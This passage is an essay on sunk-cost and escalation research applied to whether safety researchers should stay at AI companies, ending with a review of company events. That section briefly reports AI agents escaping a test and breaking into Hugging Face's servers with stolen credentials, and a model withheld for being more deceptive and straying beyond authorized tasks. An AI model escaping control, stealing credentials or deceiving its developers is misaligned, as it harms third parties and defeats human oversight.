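A more recent preprint, *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, points the other way. In one of its two preregistered experiments, participants persisted more when they believed their partner could see their decisions. The researchers hadn't predicted this, so it needs to be replicated. Participants in that experiment were working with their partner, while the observers in the trust game were strangers. Perhaps people mind more when a colleague sees them give up than when a stranger does.

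### Persisting to hide a mistake

Long before the trust experiments, economists had offered a different explanation, reputation. In 1989, Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut published a model in which managers differ in talent and learn privately how their projects are going. Switching to another project reveals that the manager's first choice was bad, and employers will conclude that the manager is probably less talented, whereas continuing hides the mistake.

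A simple example shows why this could work even on employers who understand what is going on. Suppose half of all managers are talented. Talented managers choose a good project 80% of the time, and the others 50% of the time. If everyone with a bad project stopped, employers could work out how likely a manager is to be talented:

- Manager stops: (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 29%
- Manager continues: (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 62%

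Managers with bad projects would therefore prefer to continue. If they all do, employers can no longer learn anything from a manager's decision to continue, and their estimate for someone who continues falls back to 50%. But a manager who stopped would still be admitting to a bad project, and the estimate for them would drop to 29%. So each manager has a reason to continue, as long as those 21 percentage points are worth more to them than their share of the project's losses.

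In this model, managers can protect their reputation for ability by persisting, but only while the employer can't see how the project is doing. The observers in the trust experiments knew that a competitor had a better product, so the executive had nothing to hide. They still thought better of an executive who continued, mainly because that executive seemed to have more integrity. Independent reports on projects should make managers stop sooner if they persist to hide mistakes, but would make little difference if they persist to look dependable.

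Either motive could affect people at an AI company. Leaders usually know more than outsiders about how well their safety strategy is working, so they can hide bad news by carrying on. A researcher whose friends can see that the company ignores its safety staff has less to hide, but might still worry about looking like someone who gives up.

### Other people's sacrifices

Christopher Olivola's *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (2018) reports eight experiments with 6,076 people on whether our choices are influenced by what somebody else has already spent. In one, participants imagined being full after a few bites of a very rich cake at a shared meal. The cake was either cheap and easy to get or had cost $60 at a bakery 45 minutes away. People were more willing to finish their slice if the cake had cost more, whether they or a friend had bought it, according to the Association for Psychological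 Science's *How Other People’s Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy*.

Politeness doesn't seem to explain the effect. A friend may be hurt to see an expensive cake go to waste, but the effect was no weaker when the other person wouldn't see what happened. In a later version of the cake story, it also made no obvious difference whether the buyer was a friend, an acquaintance from work or a stranger.

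Self-justification doesn't easily explain these results, because participants had no decision of their own to defend. A desire to avoid waste explains them better, but *Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste*, a preprint on four preregistered experiments with 1,481 people, challenges that explanation too. Participants persisted more after another person had put in effort, even when that effort could serve a new goal and so wouldn't be wasted. In one experiment, another person's effort had a larger effect than the participant's own. The researchers think people may persist because they feel that others expect them to.

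Olivola's participants only imagined their situations. The other preprint, which studied partners who could see each other's decisions, found that people also persist more in an actual task after a partner has worked on it. The effect of other people's investments is therefore the best-supported finding about social influences on escalation.

Feeling connected to the person who made the first decision may also make it harder to stop. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, gave 55 students a version of Staw's case in which someone else had already chosen the failing division. Students who had imagined that person's thoughts and feelings gave the division $5.29 million of the new $10 million, while students who had tried to stay objective gave it $3.87 million. In a second experiment, 54 students took over from a manager who had hired a poor employee. Those who had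 first written about a day in the manager's life from the manager's point of view gave the employee a larger pay rise and more holiday.

The third experiment had only 33 participants, all economics students. Some wrote about a time they had worked with others, and the rest about a time they had worked alone. The first group then gave the failing division $5.45 million, compared with $3.33 million from the second. Gunia and colleagues argue that people who feel connected to someone share the discomfort of that person's mistake and want to justify it. As evidence, they report that the first group felt worse about themselves after seeing the results. But that group's average was 3.00, the neutral midpoint of a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, while the second group felt slightly good about themselves.

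These experiments are too small to be strong evidence. If connection had an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment with 55 people would detect it only about one time in five. Small studies that do find an effect therefore tend to exaggerate it. Closeness made no difference in Olivola's much larger study, although being close to someone isn't quite the same as imagining their point of view.

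A recruit who takes over work on an AI company's safety team may have invested little themselves but know that colleagues they admire gave up academic careers or worked difficult nights for years to build the team. If Olivola is right, those sacrifices could make the team's strategy harder for the recruit to abandon.

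## When is staying the course reasonable?

Some researchers think their colleagues have been too quick to call persistence an error. Bad news is often ambiguous, past spending can provide useful information, some earlier sacrifices may be worth redeeming, and people sometimes stop too early. Each argument can justify staying at an AI company after bad news, but only up to a point. A numerical example shows roughly where that point is.

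### When the feedback is ambiguous

In *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, Bowen (1987) treated many apparent cases of escalation as dilemmas instead of mistakes. *Hyteresis and Uncertainty* (Bragger, Bragger and colleagues, 1998) summarizes his argument that people in the middle of a project often can't tell whether more investment will lead to success or failure. Observers call the decision escalation only after the project has failed, when they know an outcome the decision-maker didn't. In *Contrasting Perspectives on Rationality and the Analysis of Performance Outcomes*, Bowen describes a related worry that some of the errors researchers find may come from their own assumptions about what a rational person would do.

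If Bowen is right, people should keep investing longer when feedback is harder to read. Bragger and colleagues tested this with 155 students, who could spend up to $10,000 a round on marketing a new product. The first two reports showed a profit, and later ones showed losses averaging $5,000. The losses were fairly steady for half of the students and swung widely for the rest. The median student quit after about 7 rounds when losses were steady and about 12 when they varied.

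Half of the students could also pay $3,000 for a summary of the results so far and the outlook. They stopped after a median of about 5 rounds, compared with 13 for students who couldn't buy information. Including the cost of the summaries, they still spent less in total (about $43,000 versus $62,000). So people seem to persist partly to find out how things will turn out, and they stop sooner if they can find out another way.

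The students with variable reports had a decision that was easier to justify, but they lost more money by staying longer because the average loss was the same in both groups.

Staw and Jerry Ross, quoted in Bowen and Radzicki's *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (1991), argued that simple economic rules can't explain why people judge a project so favourably "when the objective facts are so bleak". Ambiguity also doesn't easily explain the poker experiments described earlier, because players could see their cards and still continued more often after their own bets. Ambiguity can even allow more bias, because mixed news is easier to read favourably than plainly bad news. Bowen's argument is a good reason not to presume that someone who stays is making a mistake, but it can't rule out that they are.

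### What past spending can reveal

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is often rational to consider past spending, because that spending can carry information, affect a reputation or use up limited money and time.

Suppose an engineer is looking for a fault that is equally likely to be in any of a machine's ten components. After nine failed checks, the tenth is certain to find it, so past effort is an excellent reason to continue. If the fault might not be in the machine, each failed check is also a reason to look elsewhere. Past effort is irrelevant to the decision only if the chance of success on the next attempt is always the same. McAfee and colleagues call this a rather special case in an earlier version of their paper, quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*.

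Past spending can also be useful evidence when memory is poor. Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely suggest in *Mnemonomics* (2011) that people forget why they started a project but remember how much they put into it, so a large investment is a clue that the prospects once looked good. In their experiment, people whose memory wasn't limited were less eager to continue after high costs, the reverse of the usual sunk-cost effect. An employee who wrote down their reasons for joining would need this clue less.

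The best evidence against the information argument comes from an experiment by Hal Arkes and Laura Hutzel in 2000. They told some participants the exact probability that a project would succeed, so past spending gave them no further information about its prospects. These participants were nevertheless more willing to continue when money had already been spent. In a second experiment, people rated success as more likely after deciding whether to invest than before. Their optimism therefore seems to be more a result of the decision than a reason for it.

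The basketball data allow a similar test, because an early pick may reflect talent that the statistics miss. In *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, Camerer and Weber (1998) first predicted each player's performance from all the available information, including draft position. They then checked whether draft position still affected playing time. It did in the second and third seasons, but the effect was about half as large as it was without this correction. Camerer and Weber note that the remaining effect might come from teams being too slow to change their minds, rather than from reluctance to give up on an expensive player.

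McAfee and colleagues argue that people invest more in a joint project if they trust the others not to quit, so a team may do better if everyone is known for staying after the project stops benefiting them individually. A safety researcher with this reputation might get longer and more important projects. But the same reputation can reduce their influence, because managers who are certain that a researcher will never resign don't need to worry about losing them by ignoring their advice.

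### Redeeming earlier sacrifices

The philosopher Thomas Kelly challenged the standard view more directly in 2004. We can't cause past events, but on Kelly's view we can change what they mean (Prindle Institute, 2022). *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes one of his examples, in which other people have made significant sacrifices for a valuable goal. Someone might reasonably prefer that those sacrifices not be in vain, and finishing the work would make them part of a success.

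*Redeeming sunk costs* (2020) considers one reply, which is to define the fallacy more narrowly. Someone who cares whether their colleagues' sacrifices pay off has another reason to want the project to succeed. Under the standard rule, they can count this as part of the value of continuing, like any other future benefit. On this definition, Kelly has described a legitimate preference about the future, and the practical question is how much weight it deserves.

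In *Sunk Costs*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Brian (2004) asks which past actions are worth redeeming. Brian gives the example of the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear that he wouldn't justify his $5 million salary. Nobody has a moral reason to redeem a baseball team's bad contract, but a colleague who gave up an academic career to build a safety team has a better case for trying to redeem that sacrifice.

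The most serious problem is that continuing redeems a sacrifice only if the project succeeds. If it fails again, there are more sacrifices to redeem, so this argument for continuing gets stronger as things get worse. Kelly mentions that people in the Soviet Union used such arguments in the late 1980s to justify staying in Afghanistan. A safety researcher may also be able to honour a colleague's work by using it elsewhere.

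### Stopping too early

Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-Escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, found that the mental budgets described earlier can make people stop investing when they should continue. Someone who has budgeted $100 to repair a bicycle and spent $90 may refuse to pay another $20, even if the repair would give them a working bicycle worth $200. An experiment with real money supported this explanation.

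People can use the advice to ignore sunk costs as an excuse to quit. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes someone who kept abandoning half-finished projects because the next one always looked better. An employee who has worked at a company for three years might similarly leave just as their work is starting to have an effect.

Heath's finding shows that past spending doesn't always make people persist, but this depends on their having a budget and noticing when they reach it, which is harder with working hours than with money. Camerer and Weber also cite Heath for the claim that escalation is often weaker when the next investment takes a different form from the earlier ones, but for most employees, another year in the job is the same kind of investment as the previous one.

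Sticking with a choice can also be reasonable when neither option is clearly better. IESE, a business school, describes work by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie on people with incomplete preferences, who can't rank all of their options. Such a person may have to choose arbitrarily, but can then sensibly keep to the choice to be consistent. This could apply to a researcher who can't decide between a company and a university, until enough bad news makes one of them clearly worse.

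### A worked example

Suppose an employee of an AI company thinks their influence is equally likely to be large or small. Each year, the company overrides safety advice with probability 0.3 if their influence is large and 0.7 if it is small. A year in the job is worth 10 if their influence is large and 1 if it is small, while a year in the best outside job is worth 3. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody knows the true ones for a real company.

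If p is the probability that their influence is large, the employee should leave when

10p + 1 × (1 − p) < 3, or p < 2/9 (about 0.22).

An override is less likely if the employee's influence is large, so each one should lower p, the probability that it is large. The size of the drop depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an override if influence is large divided by the probability if it is small, here 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43. Each override multiplies the odds of large influence by this ratio. The odds start at 1 (p = 0.50) and fall to 0.43 (p = 0.30) after one override and 0.18 (p = 0.16) after two, so the employee should leave after the second.

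Now suppose the employee explains overrides away by saying that the deadline was unusual or that the manager responsible has since moved on. Each override then multiplies their odds by 0.8 instead of 0.43.

| Overrides in a row | Correct updating | Explaining overrides away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.16 (leaves) | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
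| 5 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.21 (leaves) |

This employee stays four years longer, although they lower their estimate every time and might honestly say they respond to evidence. By the correct estimates, they lose about 5.5 units over those four years, nearly as much as the outside job would produce in two years.

Most careers also include quiet years, in which no override occurs. With these numbers, a quiet year multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33, which cancels one override. The employee should therefore leave when overrides outnumber quiet years by two. If their influence is actually small, that difference grows by an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 a year, so even an employee who reasons correctly will stay at a company that ignores them for five years on average.

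People who update correctly can also leave when they shouldn't. Even if the employee has a lot of influence, there is an 18% chance that overrides will at some point lead by two, and the employee will give up a valuable job because of bad luck.

The example assumes that a job with little influence still does a little good. If such a job instead did harm, valued at −5 a year, staying would be worth only 2.5 at even odds, and the employee shouldn't have taken the job. People who agree about every override may therefore still disagree about whether to stay, because they disagree about how much harm the job does.

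### The value of waiting to find out

The rule above covers one year at a time, but staying may also have option value, which is the worth of keeping a choice that would be lost, or hard to regain, after leaving. Bragger and colleagues describe the economist Avinash Dixit's theory that uncertainty creates a "zone of inaction", in which the best decision is to wait even though the investment is losing money.

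Suppose the employee has seen two overrides in a row and could never return after leaving. Another year in the job is worth 2.4 on average, which is 0.6 less than the outside job. But there is a 36% chance that the year will pass without an override, which would bring p back up to 0.30. The job would then be worth 3.7 a year, or 0.7 more than the alternative. If three more working years would follow, the expected gain is

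0.36 × 0.7 × 3 = 0.76,

which is more than the 0.6 it costs to wait. So the employee should stay for another year.

Waiting soon stops being worthwhile. Repeating the calculation backwards from the last year of a ten-year period shows that the employee should leave once overrides outnumber quiet years by three. Option value therefore justifies staying through one more consecutive override, but not through the four that the employee in the table explained away.

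This option value depends on how hard leaving is to reverse and how much the employee can learn inside the company that they couldn't learn outside. An employee the company would gladly rehire has less reason to wait. Staying can also give up an option, because an opening elsewhere may disappear. Waiting has no option value for someone who would stay whatever happened next year, so an employee who gives this reason for staying should be able to say what news would make them leave.

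What the employee learns may also help other people. Camerer and Weber give the example of a restaurant chain renovating one restaurant at a loss. Finishing could still make sense, because the chain would learn whether to renovate the rest. Similarly, an employee who stays another year could help others decide whether safety work inside companies is worthwhile, if the employee is free to share what they learn.

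### Rare decisions and hidden wins

Most of the value of working at an AI company may depend on a few critical decisions, such as whether to delay releasing a dangerous model. If so, large influence might be worth 50 on average instead of the example's 10, because one such decision could matter enormously. The employee should then leave only when p falls below about 0.04, which takes four overrides in a row.

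Routine overrides may also be weak evidence of what the company would do in an emergency. If the probability of an override is 0.6 when influence is large and 0.7 when it is small, the likelihood ratio is 0.86. The employee should then leave after the ninth override with the original payoffs, but only after the twenty-first with both changes.

The argument is valid, but it can justify staying for most of a career without a single success. An observer also couldn't use how long employees stayed to distinguish one whose estimate of 0.86 is accurate from the one who wrongly used 0.8. The critical decision may never come, so a better test is what the company does in smaller, similar cases, where following safety advice is expensive and there is pressure to decide quickly.

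Employees may also see wins that outsiders can't, such as a risky plan that a manager quietly dropped. Suppose the employee sees at least one such win in a year with probability 0.6 if their influence is large and 0.2 if it is small, whether or not there is also an override. A hidden win then multiplies the odds by 3. A year with both an override and a hidden win multiplies them by

0.43 × 3 = 1.29,

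which makes large influence more likely. After two such years, the employee should put the probability at 0.62, while an outsider who saw only the overrides would put it at 0.16. Neither has made a mistake, and the outsider would be wrong to call the employee's persistence escalation.

But an employee who can see hidden wins should also notice when there aren't any. An override in a year with no hidden win multiplies the odds by 0.43 × (0.4 ÷ 0.8) = 0.21, so p falls from 0.50 to 0.18, and the employee should leave after one override. Hidden wins are therefore a reason to trust insiders only if they can describe some, at least privately, rather than just assuming they exist.

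### Telling escalation from reasonable persistence

We can judge whether someone is reasonable to stay at a company better by how they respond to news than by how long they have stayed. Length of stay isn't enough to judge by, because one person can stay reasonably and another unreasonably for the same number of years.

One warning sign is holding good and bad news to different standards. Suppose an employee multiplies their odds of having influence by 0.8 after each override, but by the full 2.33 after each quiet year. One quiet year then outweighs nearly four overrides. If their influence is in fact small and the company overrides them in seven years out of ten, they would still, on average, become more confident of having influence. They would also have a more than two-in-three chance of never reaching the point of leaving.

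An employee may have good reasons to treat an override as weak evidence that their influence is small, but a quiet year must then be weaker evidence that it is large. If the probability of an override is 0.7 when influence is small, a likelihood ratio of 0.8 implies that it is 0.56 when influence is large. A quiet year should then multiply the odds of large influence by only 0.44 ÷ 0.30 = 1.47. Ratios of 0.8 for an override and 2.33 for a quiet year therefore can't both be right, however much influence the employee has.

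Another sign is a standard of success that keeps changing. An employee might join to influence which models the company releases, later say that the real aim was to publish safety research, and eventually settle for improving the culture. Each change could be sensible, since people learn what is possible in a job. The changes are more suspicious if they come only after bad news and always make the standard easier to meet or harder to check.

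*The effects of feedback equivocality on escalation of commitment* reports an experiment in which students repeatedly decided how much to spend on marketing a software product. Their early results were either clear or ambiguous, and half of the students had a standard for judging them. When the results later turned bad for everyone, only the students whose early results had been ambiguous increased their spending. Having a standard reduced the escalation. These results agree with Bowen's view that ambiguity keeps people investing, but also suggest that people with ambiguous feedback can do better if they know what would count as failure.

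Another useful test is whether the employee would join the company today. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes a similar one, which is to pretend you were magically teleported into your current situation. To answer fairly, the employee should imagine joining with the knowledge, trust and position they now have.

An employee who wouldn't join the company today may still be right to stay, because the losses from changing jobs can outweigh the benefits of a better job over the rest of their career. Their unwillingness to join is more worrying when the outside job is much better or the move would be easy. Being willing to join today doesn't prove that staying is right, because the employee's judgement of the company may already be biased in its favour.

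The same signs can reveal bad reasoning in people who left or never joined. A critic who counts every override against the company but dismisses every concession as public relations is using unequal standards. A former employee does the same if they first said the company would never delay a model for safety and then, after it did, said only a permanent halt would count.

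## What did safety staff at AI companies expect to influence, and what has happened?

Safety staff expected a careful company at the frontier to do things nobody else could, and they expected some say in whether it did. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have each gone back on an important promise about safety. But OpenAI has held back a model over safety tests, and several chief executives have called for a slowdown. Nearly all of these events have a plausible explanation that doesn't involve staff influence.

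### Why Anthropic builds frontier models

Anthropic said in its 2023 statement that its main reason for building frontier models was research. Besides the arguments described earlier, it said that researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow. It also expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only work on large models would produce convincing evidence of the danger.

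The statement included claims and plans that outsiders could later check. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it to the public. It planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. If AI safety proved practically unsolvable, the company would provide the evidence and warn others.

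Anthropic's current account puts more weight on competition. In *Claude's Constitution*, a document Anthropic uses to train Claude's character, Askell and Carlsmith describe the company's position as "a calculated bet". They argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to less careful ones. They call commercial success central to the mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more impact on policy and industry norms. A spokesperson quoted in Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) called this approach a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

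A company could perhaps do the research described in 2023 while staying slightly behind its rivals. The newer argument is stronger when the company is closer to the lead and earns more. That makes the influence premise harder to test, because employees can count a profitable product as progress on safety even in a year when the company influenced no rival or government.

### What Carlsmith hoped to do

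Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 mostly for the work itself. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explained that he wanted to help write Claude's constitution, a task he thought suited him unusually well, and to see how the plans he had written about from a distance might work in practice. He took seriously the objection that most catastrophic risk comes from models that disobey their instructions, which better instructions wouldn't fix. But he thought models following badly chosen instructions could be dangerous too.

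Carlsmith also thought that Anthropic was probably good for the world, though he was less sure than he would have liked. His main reason was that frontier companies are unusually well placed to take certain actions:

- setting good practices and pushing the rest of the industry to adopt them
- doing safety research on the most capable models and sharing the results
- showing the public when models behave alarmingly
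- switching to large-scale safety research done by AI systems when the time is right
- arguing for suitable regulation and pauses
- telling officials and the public what is happening, and raising the alarm if necessary

In a footnote to this list, Carlsmith says he is wary of counting on Anthropic to do such things if they would significantly hurt its commercial success, especially if the damage would be crippling. This is a large qualification, because while publishing research usually does a company little commercial harm, a pause could lose it most of its business.

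His narrower hope seems to have come true. The constitution's acknowledgements credit him with writing significant parts of many sections and playing a core role in revising the text, and Anthropic says the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour. So a recruit can influence something important. But a trustworthy model is also good for business, so the company had little reason to resist his influence. Helping to write the constitution also doesn't give him a say in how fast Anthropic builds the next model.

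### The critics' case

Critics also expect companies to avoid expensive safety measures, and some draw the harsher conclusion that the companies' concern for safety is sincere but shallow. They think a company will fund safety research, publish policies and support regulation as long as it gives up little by doing so. When safety conflicts with building more capable models, they expect the company to put the models first and its employees to find reasons why this was the responsible decision. Those who can't accept the reasons leave or lose their jobs. On this view, nobody has to be lying, and most safety staff can honestly feel that they are doing good.

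Others think safety work inside these companies is harmful. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, but it also helped make chatbots marketable. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. Managers can also tell employees to do work they didn't join to do.

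Critics doubt that a newcomer could change a company's direction. The newcomer would have to reach a senior position without adopting the company's outlook, oppose its commercial interests and withstand the reaction. Some employees plan to stay so that they can warn the public in an emergency, but the company may show its most sensitive information only to senior staff. The danger may also never become obvious to outsiders.

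In a reply to Ellen, 80,000 Hours defended recommending jobs at these companies, including some outside safety. Another commenter argued that if safety-minded people refuse these jobs, people who care less about safety will take them, and the company's shared beliefs will shift toward theirs. Some defenders also see room for a bargain, because teams that build more capable models hate delays but mind much less giving up a few per cent of their computing power, which would be an enormous amount for safety researchers.

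Carlsmith and the critics both doubt that a company will protect safety when doing so requires a large sacrifice. They disagree about how much good its less demanding safety measures do, and whether that good outweighs the harm of building the models. Another safety paper is therefore weak evidence about whether the company would compromise on safety under pressure. Events in which safety required a sacrifice from the company are more informative.

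### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. By May 2024, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had broken up the team. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups, which does not explain the missing computing power.

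OpenAI broke a public and specific promise of computing power, even though doing so was embarrassing. This is strong evidence that safety staff had little influence over its budget at the time. It is also evidence against the idea of a bargain, since computing power was supposed to be what companies would give up most easily.

But the announcement didn't say how much of the 20% the team would get in each of the four years, so OpenAI could have argued that most of it was still to come. Internal politics may also have mattered, because Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, had supported the board's failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. If the team lost its computing power for that reason, other safety teams might do better, but their resources might still depend on staying on good terms with the chief executive.

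### Anthropic's revised safety policy

Anthropic made its planned public commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. Anthropic promised to stop if the safeguards weren't ready, regardless of what its rivals did. It dropped that promise when it revised the policy in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called this the removal of "a core safety commitment".

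According to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*, the revision also required outside experts to review the company's safety assessments under certain conditions. Anthropic published a roadmap of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which would require governments to coordinate.

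Anthropic's explanation was that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said it had become harder to tell whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, particularly in biology.

This event fits the critics' prediction best, because Anthropic gave up the promise as it was becoming harder to keep. Whether it also shows that staff lacked influence depends on what they wanted. Some may have thought the company would never keep the old promise under pressure, and that outside reviews would restrain it more. If these staff pushed for the revision, it is evidence that they had influence.

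The explanation also fits poorly with the idea of a race to the top. If rivals follow good examples, a pause by Anthropic alone should encourage them to pause too, yet Anthropic now expects them to carry on. Rivals did follow its example when doing so required less sacrifice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published similar policies within a year of Anthropic's first one, though governments were also asking for such policies at the time.

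Some people at Anthropic may have expected the revision and so would not have seen it as bad news. Three months earlier, Carlsmith had said that smaller changes to the same policy might have been reasonable but showed the limits of relying on voluntary policies, especially as competition increased. Someone who joined with that view had less reason to change their mind in February than someone who joined because of the promise.

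### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) traces the dispute to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to investigate.

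Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which he said was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

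If the researchers are right, safety staff can lose their jobs for being too thorough, and colleagues will probably be more careful about what they say. The case reveals little about safety staff's influence if it was about confidentiality, as OpenAI says. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company may enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have caused it trouble. Outsiders can't tell which account is right because OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers shared.

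The case also contains some evidence of earlier influence. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to allow independent safety monitors inside the company. We don't know whether the safety staff or the public reaction to the break-in had persuaded OpenAI to make that promise.

### The model OpenAI held back

Less than two weeks before news of the dismissals, Reuters reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

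This is the clearest case of safety tests causing the kind of delay that critics say companies won't accept. Safety staff normally design and run such tests, so their work probably affected the release directly. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases more generally.

However, OpenAI had ordinary business reasons to wait. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions, and another break-in so soon after July could have been very expensive. The delay was also short. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *AI #195* (November 2026). A harder test would be a model that customers liked and that seemed safe to sell, but that safety staff considered dangerous for the company to use in its own research. If OpenAI held it back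 for many months, business reasons would be a much less convincing explanation.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic made another costly decision in February 2026, when it refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Even some people who think safety always gives way to other priorities have treated this dispute as a possible exception. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company later listed the dispute among the risks to its business when it sold shares to the public.

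The refusal suggests that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses to uphold its principles, but it doesn't show that staff pressure caused the decision. Its leaders may have already held the same view, and giving in could have damaged its reputation with employees and customers. The dispute was also about how the military could use Claude, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would slow its development of more capable models.

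### The employees' letter and the calls for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered the letter and the escapes of AI models from testing at OpenAI and Anthropic.

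The letter shows that many employees wanted more control over the pace and were willing to say so publicly. They addressed the government, so the letter isn't direct evidence that they could influence their employers. They may not have expected to get what they wanted from inside, or they may have thought that no company could solve the problem alone. They were a minority, as Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees.

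In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

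The timing is consistent with employees having persuaded their leaders, but other events could also have influenced them. Models had escaped from testing at two companies. In September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the warning started conversations across the industry about the speed of AI development. The leaders may also have changed their minds because AI was advancing so quickly.

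A slowdown that applies to every company also hurts each one much less than slowing down alone would. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape regulation for their own benefit. He may be right, but a company that sincerely wanted to slow down and couldn't do so alone would propose much the same thing.

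Anthropic's voluntary actions would be more informative, but the evidence on them is mixed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the document the company published before selling shares as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company whether or not other companies do, but will do the rest of what it proposes only if the whole industry does. He also notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

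Amodei gave a different impression in a CNBC interview that Huamani quotes. He said the company could now drive at 200 miles an hour but had chosen something more like 90, and was using the difference to build its models in the right way. If that is true, Anthropic is already moving much more slowly than it could. But outsiders can't check a driving metaphor, and Amodei didn't say which projects the company had delayed.

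### Why this feedback is hard to read

The events aren't independent. The July escapes led to METR's investigation, which Korbak connects with the dismissals, and they probably made OpenAI more cautious about its next model. They may also have made executives more willing to call for a slowdown. An employee who treats each event as separate evidence, as in the earlier updating example, will become too confident in one direction or the other.

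The events that become public are also an unusual sample. Outsiders notice a broken promise because the company made it publicly, and they hear about dismissals because the people involved object. They rarely hear about the hidden wins discussed earlier, or about a warning that a researcher decided not to give. Companies also have reason to advertise decisions that make them look careful, so it is hard to say whether the public record makes staff influence look larger or smaller than it is.

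Employees can also interpret news about another company in opposite ways. When OpenAI failed to provide the promised computing power, an Anthropic employee could see it as a sign that companies in general don't keep such promises. They could also see it as proof that the world needs a more careful company, and feel better about their own job. Both conclusions are reasonable up to a point, but bad news about a rival will never discourage someone who always draws the second.

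Neither side has said precisely what would prove it wrong. Supporters of the influence premise rarely specify how much influence they expect, or by when. Critics can dismiss almost any safety measure as cheap or good for public relations, because a company that survives an expensive decision can usually get some good publicity from it. The critics' view would be easier to test if they said beforehand how long a delay, or how much lost revenue, would change their minds.

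We can't tell who influenced whom when safety staff and their leaders want the same thing. Anthropic's founders came from the same community as many of its early employees, so the company might have made the same careful decisions without pressure from staff. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control for a long time through a special share. He also says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to help govern the company. That gives employees some power when they agree with the founders, but not necessarily when they disagree.

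The best evidence would therefore come from cases in which safety staff and senior managers disagreed and outsiders could see who prevailed. The missing computing power is such a case, and the dismissals may be another. Staff lost both times, but people are more likely to go public about an argument they lost than one they won. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone senior wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

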